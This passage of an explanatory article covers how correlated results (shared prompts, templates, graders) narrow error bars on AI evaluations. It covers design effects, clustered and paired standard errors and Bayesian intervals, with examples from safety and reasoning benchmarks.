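# Correlated errors across repeated AI evaluations and the overstatement of reliability

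## What an error bar on an AI evaluation assumes

An AI evaluation tests how an AI model behaves. The tester runs the model on a set of items (questions, prompts or longer tasks), and each answer is called a completion. A grader, which may be a person, a program or a second language model, decides whether each completion counts as a failure. In a safety evaluation, a failure might be a usable recipe for a poison or a lie to the user. The failure rate is the share of completions that fail, and AI companies cite low failure rates as evidence that a model is safe to release.

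Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which covered 328 prompts that the company had held out for testing. On four of them, or 1.2%, the model gave a response that ranked as more harmful than a standard refusal. A reader of the card wants to know how often the deployed model will misbehave on other prompts, and how far that rate might be from 1.2%.

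Error bars are the usual way to express the uncertainty in an evaluation result. They shrink as the number of results grows, which is appropriate as long as each result adds new information. But many results in AI evaluations share a template, a prompt, a training run, an attacker or a grader, so their outcomes tend to be alike. A thousand such results can carry only as much information as two hundred independent ones, or far fewer. The usual error bar treats them as independent, so it is too narrow and makes the safety claim look better supported than it is.

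### Where independence enters

Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts and samples 10 completions for each, and the grader marks 50 of the 1,000 completions as failures. The estimated failure rate p is 5%. Its standard error, meaning the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates that arises from sampling, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of results. Here that comes to √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers report this standard error beside every score, on condition that the items are independent draws.

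The condition comes in at one step of the derivation. Write each result as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A single result then has variance p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of n results is

(1/n²) × [the sum of n variances + the sum of n(n − 1) covariances]

The covariance of two results measures how far they move together. It is positive when a failure on one makes a failure on the other more likely. Two results are independent if someone who knows the overall failure rate learns nothing about one from seeing the other, and their covariance is then zero. The textbook formula assumes that every covariance is zero, which removes 999,000 terms from the sum when there are 1,000 results. The n variances that remain add up to n·p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error.

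The assumption that errors are independent is hard to believe for ten completions of the same prompt, because whatever makes the prompt hard or tempting for the model affects all ten. The variance calculation therefore has to include the covariances between completions. Because of this shared effect, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that turn harmful after narrow training, computes its statistics within each prompt before combining prompts.

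Call a group of results that share something a cluster, and let m be the number of results in each. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the covariance of two results in the same cluster divided by the variance of a single result. It is 0 when results in a cluster agree no more than chance would make them agree, and 1 when they always agree. Each of the n results has m − 1 companions in its cluster, so n(m − 1) pairs have covariance ρp(1 − p). Pairs that straddle two clusters keep a covariance of zero. The variance of the average becomes

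(1/n²) × [n·p(1 − p) + n(m − 1)·ρp(1 − p)] = (p(1 − p)/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in the last bracket is the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by this factor, and it is the number of independent results that would give the same precision. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this identity for repeated yes-or-no attempts at one problem and confirms it by simulation.

In the developer's test, m is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 completions give as much information as about 182 independent ones. The standard error is 1.6 points instead of 0.7, and the interval runs from 1.8% to 8.2%. Fewer than one in a hundred pairs of results are correlated (9,000 of the 999,000), but they multiply the variance by more than five.

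With a ρ of 0.5, if one completion of a prompt fails, the chance that another completion of the same prompt fails is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 52.5% here, compared with 5% if failures were independent. A test would show this pattern if nine or ten of the hundred prompts made the model fail about half the time and the others never did. The developer's score would then depend mainly on how many of those prompts happened to be in the set.

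Sampling more completions per prompt barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 per prompt, the developer has 10,000 results, a design effect of 50.5 and an effective sample size of 198. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 200 here. For a single cluster the limit is 1/ρ, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that the number of results needed goes to infinity as the precision a tester wants approaches the most that this limit allows.

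The effective sample size describes only variance. Kaur warns against using it in exact binomial formulas as though it were a real count of 182 independent trials. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability, is sounder there, especially when failures are few.

### Measured sizes

Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using the same 350 prompts across eight model variants and three guardrail settings. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has an average of about 45 questions per underlying rule.

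| Evaluation | Cluster | Results per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 407 of 2,400 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | prompt | about 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | about 1,716 of 8,830 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | rule | about 45 | about 0.90 | about 40 | about 130 |

The sycophancy audit used the ordinary formula and reports that its intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow, although the direction of every main effect held up in a prompt-level test. For a model with 75% accuracy on *DiagnosticIQ*, the corrected interval is ±7.5 points instead of ±1.2. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found practically no variance inflation in votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Few prompts occur there more than once, so m is close to 1, and so is the design effect, whatever the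 value of ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the formula predicts the spread of real scores. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants, and scored a small open model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed 13 to 14 points wide, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

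With a ρ of 0.74 from a separate set of questions, Qiu's correction predicted a standard error of 9.4 points for the ten-template draws, close to the observed 9.2. It was less accurate for the ratio between the two designs, predicting 2.77 when the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template draws used up much of a limited stock of templates, which made their scores vary less than the textbook formula predicts.

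Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty and found a high ρ of 0.40. The formula fit well, but the extra spread disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Whether a cluster belongs in the calculation therefore depends on what would change if somebody ran the test again.

### Which performance the error bar describes

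*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a test's fixed items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to them. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

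It matters because the variance of a result has two parts. Let prompt i have its own failure probability pᵢ. Then

p(1 − p) = the variance of pᵢ across prompts + the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of prompts, and the second comes from chance in sampling a completion for a fixed prompt. ρ is the first part as a share of the total. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines ρ the same way for a coding experiment, as the share of variance between tasks rather than between repeats of one task.

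If the claim concerns only the developer's 100 prompts, a repeat of the test would use the same prompts, so only the second part of the variance counts. The standard error is then √((1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n), or 0.5 points. If the claim concerns all prompts of this kind, a repeat would use 100 new prompts, so both parts count and the standard error is 1.6 points. The textbook figure of 0.7 points is too large for the first claim and much too small for the second.

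NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, illustrates the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simplest interval, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

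Miller adopts the second target, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. For repeated completions, this means averaging them within each question and then computing the standard error across the question averages. Miller warns that pooling every completion "would violate the assumption of independent draws". When several questions share a passage or template, a clustered standard error estimates the missing covariances from the data.

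Most safety claims depend on generalized accuracy, since users will send prompts the tester never wrote. Accuracy on the fixed set is the right measure for a narrower purpose, such as checking whether a patch reduced failures on prompts that used to break a model.

Shared prompts can help when comparing models. A prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for another, so when both answer it, much of that difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. In *Who Gets Named*, the design effect of 5.9 applied to comparisons between groups of prompts, but for comparisons between models it "would correct in the wrong direction". The study instead tested differences between models by shuffling outcomes within each prompt.

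Even generalized accuracy applies only to items like those in the test. Those items may not resemble what a model receives in use, and a standard error does not measure that difference. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Kaur points out that ordinary queries are only part of what a deployed model receives. The benchmarks could still closely resemble real attacks.

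### The same error in other sciences

The design effect comes from survey sampling, where the usual reference is Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. Interviewers save money by visiting several households on one street, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. The same arithmetic works for other kinds of clusters. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied it to five language models that each judged the same software packages, and estimated that the five verdicts were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

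Psychologists encountered the problem in experiments that used word lists. A typical experiment tested many participants on a few dozen words. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but treated the words as though they were the whole language. Herbert H. Clark named this "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper, although *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* recounts that Coleman had raised the issue in 1964. Forster and Dickinson simulated the consequences in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

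In AI evaluation, the fallacy is to compute an error bar for benchmark accuracy and attach it to a claim about generalized accuracy. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error. It is harmless when a researcher draws conclusions only about the words tested. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a related mistake in studies of prompt wording. In many of them, researchers take a single completion per prompt and so mistake chance variation between completions for an effect of the wording.

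Ecologists call this problem pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher compares how fast maple leaves rot at two depths in a lake. The researcher sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot one metre down and eight at a single spot ten metres down, then runs a significance test on the sixteen bags. A significant result shows that the two spots differ, but it is no evidence that the two depths differ in how fast leaves rot, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

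Ten completions of one prompt, like eight bags at one spot, are repeated measurements of a single case. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) identifies a similar threat to validity, in which a researcher samples 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite Kish, Hurlbert and Miller to justify analysing results by item.

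### Error that more results do not reduce

All of the error bars above describe random error, which shrinks as independent results are added. Quadrupling the number of independent results halves the standard error. Adding more results does not reduce an error that they all share.

If a model's true failure rate is 5% and the grader misses one failure in five, the measured rate will be near 4%. With 100,000 independent completions, the standard error is 0.06 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.9% to 4.1% and excludes the true rate. Repeating the test would produce nearly the same wrong number. Lin describes the same problem in personality tests on language models, where a bias from the training data shifts all the scores in one direction, yet repeat measurements still agree.

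The design effect can indicate how much a single grader reduces the effective sample size, if the grader is treated as one draw from all the graders the tester might have used. If that grader marks every completion, the whole evaluation is one cluster, so m equals n and the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a ρ of 0.01 limits it to 100, however many completions the developer collects.

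A tester with only one cluster cannot estimate ρ from the evaluation's own results, because the estimate relies on differences between clusters. Qiu encountered this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When all 40 tasks in a draw came from one repository, a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories had only one to resample, and none of its intervals contained the true score. Qiu restored coverage to about 95% by taking ρ from other systems' earlier results on the same benchmark. For an error in the grader or the training run, the comparable step is to add a second grader or train the model again.

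## Questions that share a passage, template or scenario

Test writers often produce questions in groups. A reading test asks several questions about each passage, and a multilingual test asks the same question in many languages. GSM-Symbolic and *DiagnosticIQ* generate their questions from templates and rules. Safety testers reword one harmful request several times, or reuse a sentence with a different crime. According to Kaur, real safety benchmarks come from a modest number of such templates and paraphrase families. A model that refuses one request in a family will probably refuse the others.

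The usual way to allow for such agreement is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that Miller recommends for AI evaluations. It works well when the tester knows which items belong together and has many groups of them, but in safety testing either condition can fail.

### Near-duplicate requests in safety benchmarks

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how similar the requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench are to one another. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to any other request reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they did the same with equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicated. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had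 far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, but its rate at 0.85 was still 16%, compared with 3.5% for its mathematics sample.

How much precision a benchmark loses depends on the size of its groups of near-identical requests as well as on these percentages. If 234 requests each have a near-identical partner, they could form 117 pairs or a single group of 234, and the single group would reduce precision far more.

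*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has 200 questions on harmful topics. Of these, 66 come from a single collection about laboratory protocols and fall into 28 groups of nearly identical text, the largest of which hold 12, 9 and 7 questions. Counting each group once leaves 162 distinct questions, from which *FUSE* calculates that an interval based on 200 is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

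That factor is right for a score that gives every group equal weight, but the scores in *FUSE* are averages over responses, so a group of 12 counts twelve times as much as a single question. If the questions in a group always had the same outcome, the variance would be proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes, 486, instead of the number of questions, 200. The interval would then be too narrow by a factor of √(486/200), or about 1.56, and the 200 questions would be equivalent to about 82 independent ones. The true factor depends on how often near-identical questions have the same outcome.

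Similar wording is only indirect evidence that results are correlated, because a model may refuse one of two near-identical requests and answer the other. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) analysed the results directly and found that models' performance on different prompts is correlated in a non-random way, partly because the prompts have similar meanings and partly because they trigger the same weaknesses. Accounting for these correlations can change how models rank on major benchmarks.

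In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) measured how closely attack prompts cluster by meaning. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tightly clustered ones. Three subsets of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and four subsets of Garak, a tool that probes models for security weaknesses, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

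Llewellyn and colleagues ran the Garak prompts 25 times on each of two small open language models to see whether similar prompts had similar outcomes. They fitted a statistical model in which all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. Its average error on held-out results was 4% to 73% smaller than that of statistical models without clusters. For one of the two language models, the improvement was largest on prompts meant to make it print terminal control codes, and smallest on instructions hidden in a text for translation. Wording evidently predicts shared outcomes much better for some attacks than for others. Across the tests, clusters contained an average of 1.3 to 5.6 prompts.

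Safety benchmarks are often small, which limits the precision of their results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put the typical benchmark at 100 to 500 harmful prompts and cite evaluations that used only 40. They describe AdvBench and XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, as highly repetitive in structure. Even with 150 independent prompts, an attack that succeeds on half of them has a 95% interval of 42% to 58% for its success rate.

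### The clustered standard error

Miller's formula starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds the covariances that the ordinary formula leaves out:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

Here s_{i,c} is the result on question i in cluster c, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and s̄ is the average of all n results. Each product compares two questions from the same cluster. It is positive if both results are above the average or both are below it, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The three sums run over every cluster, every question in the cluster, and every other question in that cluster. Dividing the total by n² gives its contribution to the variance of the average. The method assumes that clusters are independent, so the formula leaves out products of questions from different clusters.

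The tester does not need a value for ρ, and neither ρ nor cluster size has to be the same throughout the test. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If results within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one result.

Suppose a model takes a test of 20 questions, five from each of four templates, and passes every question from three templates but fails every question from the fourth. The failure rate is 0.25, and the ordinary standard error, which treats the questions as independent, is √(0.25 × 0.75/20), or about 0.10. To account for the shared templates, we multiply the deviations from the average for each ordered pair of different questions within a template, then add the products. Each pass deviates by −0.25 and each failure by +0.75. A template has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs, so each passed template contributes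 20 × 0.0625 = 1.25 and the failed one contributes 20 × 0.5625 = 11.25. The total is 15, which divided by 20² is 0.0375. Adding the ordinary variance of 0.0094 gives 0.0469, so the corrected standard error is about 0.22, the same as for four independent results with one failure.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

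| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information in total, partly because it has about 16 questions per passage, compared with about three in RACE-H. Results on questions about the same passage are also more strongly correlated in DROP. If the clusters were equal in size, the ratios would imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. A reader who sees only the number of questions would misjudge which score is more precise, so Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters as well.

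In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated tests with 250 clusters and obtained average ratios of 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1. The ratio was higher when the correlation was stronger and the clusters were larger.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less often than an old one. If both models answer the same questions, the tester can subtract one model's result from the other's on each question and work with the differences. Miller's paired standard error is

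SE_paired = √( Var(s_A − s_B)/n )

where Var(s_A − s_B) is the variance of the differences across questions. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. If the two models' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their scores.

When the questions come in clusters, the tester applies the clustered formula to the differences. Let d_{i,c} be the difference on question i in cluster c, and d̄ the average difference. Then

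SE_paired,clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_{i,c} − d̄)(d_{j,c} − d̄) )

In this version the sums include each question paired with itself, which supplies the ordinary variance.

Miller illustrates the effect with two invented models that score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, each with an ordinary standard error of 0.9 points. If the two scores were independent, the 2.7-point gap would have a standard error of 1.3 points and would look significant. Clustering by problem raises the models' standard errors to 1.6 and 1.5 points, and the gap's standard error to 2.2. Pairing the models' scores then lowers the gap's standard error to 1.7. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 6.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

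Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that two models share, but the differences between their scores can still cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects with an average of about 859 questions each. The median ρ of the differences was 0.001, and the median design effect was 1.88. But two of the pairs had design effects of 31.5 and 6.7, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. With clusters this large, a ρ of 0.036 was enough to produce the design effect of 31.5.

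Mandujano Reyes offers a regression for comparing more than two models, with one random effect for each cluster and one for each question. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the regression gave a standard error of 1.30 points for the difference between two models, close to the 1.28 from a paired analysis. Leaving out the question effect raised the standard error to 1.57, about what an unpaired analysis gives. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly in paired tests, and three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

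Mandujano Reyes presents the regression as a generalization of Miller's formulas. Unlike the paired-clustered formula, however, the regression does not account for a lead concentrated in a few subjects, which is the pattern behind the design effect of 31.5. Both random effects are the same for every model, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one model's score from another's. To account for such a lead, the analyst would have to add a random effect for each combination of model and subject.

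### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and its accuracy depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of questions. In the example with four templates, the template failure rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The formula underestimates the variance because it measures the spread of these rates around their own average, which they lie closer to than to the true rate. With C clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (C − 1)/C times the true variance, so it is 25% too small with four clusters and 2% too small with 50.

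The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it assumes the standard error is known exactly. The t distribution allows for uncertainty in the standard error and gives a multiplier of 3.18 for four clusters.

Suppose each of the four templates has a 25% chance of failing as a whole, independently of the others. Over many repeats of this test, the ordinary 95% interval would contain the true failure rate 42% of the time, and the clustered interval 63% of the time. Correcting both the variance and the multiplier would raise the clustered interval's coverage only to 68%. In 32% of repeats no template fails, so all the results are identical, the standard error is zero, and no multiplier can widen the interval.

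Qiu observed the same decline in real results, using a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly redraws whole clusters with replacement, recomputes the score each time, and takes the interval from the spread of those scores. For sets of 100 mathematics problems, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For sets of 40 programming tasks, they contained it 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two.

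Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies intervals of ±1.96 standard errors when samples are large. In the clustered simulations, they drew an overall success rate θ at random between 0 and 1 and gave each cluster its own rate from a Beta distribution centred on θ. A parameter d controlled how far the cluster rates strayed from θ, with ρ equal to 1/(1 + d). For each of 100 values of θ, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained θ.

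Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value θ only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 independent questions. When the questions were clustered and the datasets were small, both the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered interval fell short of their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly had the right coverage at every dataset size.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated strong clustering, with half of the values from their distribution for d corresponding to a ρ above 0.59. Qiu's estimate for templates in GSM-Symbolic was similarly high, at 0.74, but the median for repositories in SWE-bench Verified was only 0.034 across submitted systems. Ordinary intervals should do less badly when clustering is that weak.

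The Bayesian method uses the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a cluster when the cluster's own success rate is unknown. It has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from broad prior distributions.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of successes in every cluster.
3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to those weights.
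4. Take the middle 95% of the resampled values as the interval.

The calculation took at most 200 milliseconds. It can also use failures instead of successes, as in the four-template example. If questions from the same template always agree, the method treats the data as four results with one failure, and the interval for the failure rate is 5% to 72%. The clustered standard error gives −17% to 67%, which includes impossible negative rates. If all four templates had passed, the clustered interval would have been a single point at zero, while the Bayesian interval would have extended up to 52%.

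With so few clusters, the data contain little information about d, which sets the strength of the clustering, so the prior strongly affects the interval's width. Bowyer and colleagues tested wrong priors and found that coverage stayed close to the stated level, but they changed the distribution of θ, not that of d. When they fixed θ, the most extreme value was 0.95, a failure rate of 5%, and many safety claims concern rates well below that.

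Didenko and colleagues trace the econometric rule of thumb of having at least about 50 clusters to the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. With 11 to 20 clusters, they write, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. DROP, RACE-H and MGSM are far above the minimum, but MMLU-Pro is well below it if its 14 subjects are the clusters.

Econometricians have also devised corrections for small numbers of clusters, but Qiu points out that these corrections still rely on the clusters in the sample. Taking ρ from separate data worked for SWE-bench Verified. It also restored coverage on GSM-Symbolic to between 93% and 98%, with pilot data from only 15 original questions. The approach failed when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of 85% for 20 templates and 76% for ten.

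### When to cluster at all

Each test question can be grouped by subject, template, author and language, and results may correlate within any of these groups. Economists usually cluster standard errors because outcomes within a group are correlated, and that reason would justify clustering by all of these.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the design of the study should determine whether to cluster standard errors. Clustering is appropriate if the researcher sampled some clusters from a larger population, because a repeat of the study would then include clusters that this one missed. It is also appropriate if the researcher assigned a treatment to whole clusters instead of individual units. If neither applies, correlation within groups does not justify a wider interval.

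Qiu's results on SWE-bench Verified support the sampling half of this argument. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks. When Qiu drew eight of them and took five tasks from each, scores varied 0.96 times as much as with 40 tasks chosen at random, even though tasks from the same repository are correlated. The choice of repositories made little difference because each sample included most of the ten. When Qiu drew two repositories and took 20 tasks from each, scores varied 1.25 times as much as with random tasks, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

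By the same reasoning, someone who reports a score on MGSM should cluster by problem, since another version of the test would use other problems. Clustering by language would be wrong if the claim concerns only the test's ten languages. One subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, has 300 questions in each of seven categories. If the claim covers only these categories, a repeat of the test would use the same ones, and treating them as seven random clusters would widen the interval for no reason.

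Because of how prompts were assigned, *Who Gets Named* applied its design effect to comparisons between groups of prompts but not between models. Each prompt belonged to only one group, while every model answered every prompt. A developer who tests an old safety filter on half of the templates and a new one on the other half should likewise cluster by template, because an apparent difference between the filters could come from the templates.

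The sampling rule is harder to apply to benchmarks than to surveys, because benchmark writers seldom draw their templates from a defined population. Ailem and colleagues say that test prompts are generally not a random sample from the real-world distribution of interest, which varies by use. The tester therefore has to decide what the claim covers. It should allow for new templates only if it is about generalized accuracy rather than benchmark accuracy.

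Miller's advice is compatible with this view, since it recommends clustering when questions are drawn in related groups, a criterion based on the test's design rather than its results. Correlation still determines how much clustering changes the interval. If templates have no effect on the results, clustering by template will leave the interval about as wide as before.

### Clusters that nobody recorded

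A tester can cluster by template only if somebody recorded which template each item came from. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found that none reported the dependence between results. If the developer has published the prompts, an outside reader of such a document has to reconstruct the groups from them.

One way to find related questions is to group prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. In Golchin and Wetter's analysis of AdvBench, just over 11% of requests were duplicates at a threshold of 0.99, more than 45% at 0.95 and about 89% at 0.85. The measure of similarity matters too. *FUSE* compares overlapping strings of eight characters, which is good at finding copied text but would miss the same question asked in different words.

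Llewellyn and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by treating the number of clusters as unknown. Their method tries many possible numbers, groups the embeddings accordingly, and gives more weight to groupings that explain the model's results well. Before using any results, it assumes there are about half as many clusters as prompts. Its predictions were close to those based on human judgements of which prompts belong together, and slightly better for the terminal-code attacks. But the choice of text representation mattered. In a test of attacks that ask a model to repeat something endlessly, grouping by embeddings reduced the prediction error for one model by 37%, while grouping by word frequencies reduced it by about 5%.

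This method's intervals also have a different meaning from Miller's. The overall success rate is the average over the clusters in the test, so the interval applies only to those clusters, not to new ones. For terminal-code attacks on one model, the interval ran from 24% to 28%, much narrower than the ordinary interval of 22% to 40%. A tester who wants to make a claim about new attack templates could use the inferred clusters in a clustered standard error or in Bowyer and colleagues' beta-binomial model instead.

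Even when a benchmark records each question's template, the template can be the wrong level for grouping questions. The 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic come from 100 original problems, each of which appears at two or three levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the templates, separately within each difficulty level, into one set for estimating ρ and another for checking the prediction. Most of the original problems in the first set also appeared in the second, in an easier or harder version, so Qiu had to split the data again by original problem. A safety benchmark has the same structure if its author writes a few harmful scenarios, turns each into several templates and fills in each template many times. If the claim is meant to cover new scenarios, the questions should be clustered by scenario, and there may be very few scenarios.

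Benchmark authors could prevent most of this guesswork by recording each item's source, at every level, when they create the item. Kaur notes that when developers run an evaluation, they already have the information needed to report dependence.

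## Repeated answers to the same question

When a tester samples several completions of each prompt, the clusters are already known, because the completions of each prompt form one. Testers resample because the same model can refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. The extra completions reduce the variance from sampling answers to a fixed prompt, but not the variance from the choice of prompts.

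### Independent for each prompt, correlated in the pool

Suppose a model fails on prompt A 90% of the time and on prompt B 10% of the time, and every completion uses fresh randomness. For someone who knows these rates, one completion of prompt A gives no information about the next, so the completions are independent given the prompt. A second observer knows only that the overall failure rate is 50%, and sees a failure without knowing which prompt produced it. The failure probably came from prompt A, so for this observer the chance that another completion of the same prompt will fail rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

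Results from the same prompt are correlated because they share its difficulty, even though no completion influenced any other. The covariance between two such results equals the variance of the failure probabilities across prompts, which here is 0.4², or 0.16. Dividing this by 0.25, the variance of a single result, gives a correlation ρ of 0.64.

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, measured correlation both within prompts and with all prompts pooled. They queried eight language-model classifiers 100 times on each of 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses to be classified as safe or unsafe. Correlations between pairs of classifiers, computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts, ranged from −0.10 to 0.15. When they pooled all 2,000 calls per classifier, the correlations reached 0.69. They also tested whether all eight classifiers'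 answers to a prompt were jointly independent by comparing them with shuffled answers. The test rejected independence on one of the 20 prompts, as expected by chance at the 5% level.

These are correlations between different classifiers, so 0.69 is not an estimate of ρ for repeated answers from one model. Repeated calls to one model are also more likely to affect each other than calls to separate models are, for example if a server returns a cached answer. Engineers at the job site Indeed compared ways of computing intervals from repeated answers, and they list as an assumption that calls don't affect each other. A tester can check this by comparing consecutive completions with completions collected hours apart. If the consecutive ones agree more often, they are not independent even given the prompt.

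### What more answers per item buy

Let n now be the number of items and K the number of answers to each. Write B for the variance of the failure probabilities pᵢ between items, and W for the average variance within an item, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of the overall score is

(B + W/K)/n

More items reduce both parts, while more answers reduce only W. Since ρ is B/(B + W), taking K answers instead of one multiplies the variance by

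ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

Miller works through the case of uniformly distributed difficulty, where every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3 and the factor becomes (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers per item remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five ninths. More answers can never remove more than two thirds, so the interval never narrows below about 58% of its single-answer width. The tester could reach that same width with three times as many items and one answer to each.

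Unless ρ is small, the effective sample size per item quickly approaches its limit of 1/ρ:

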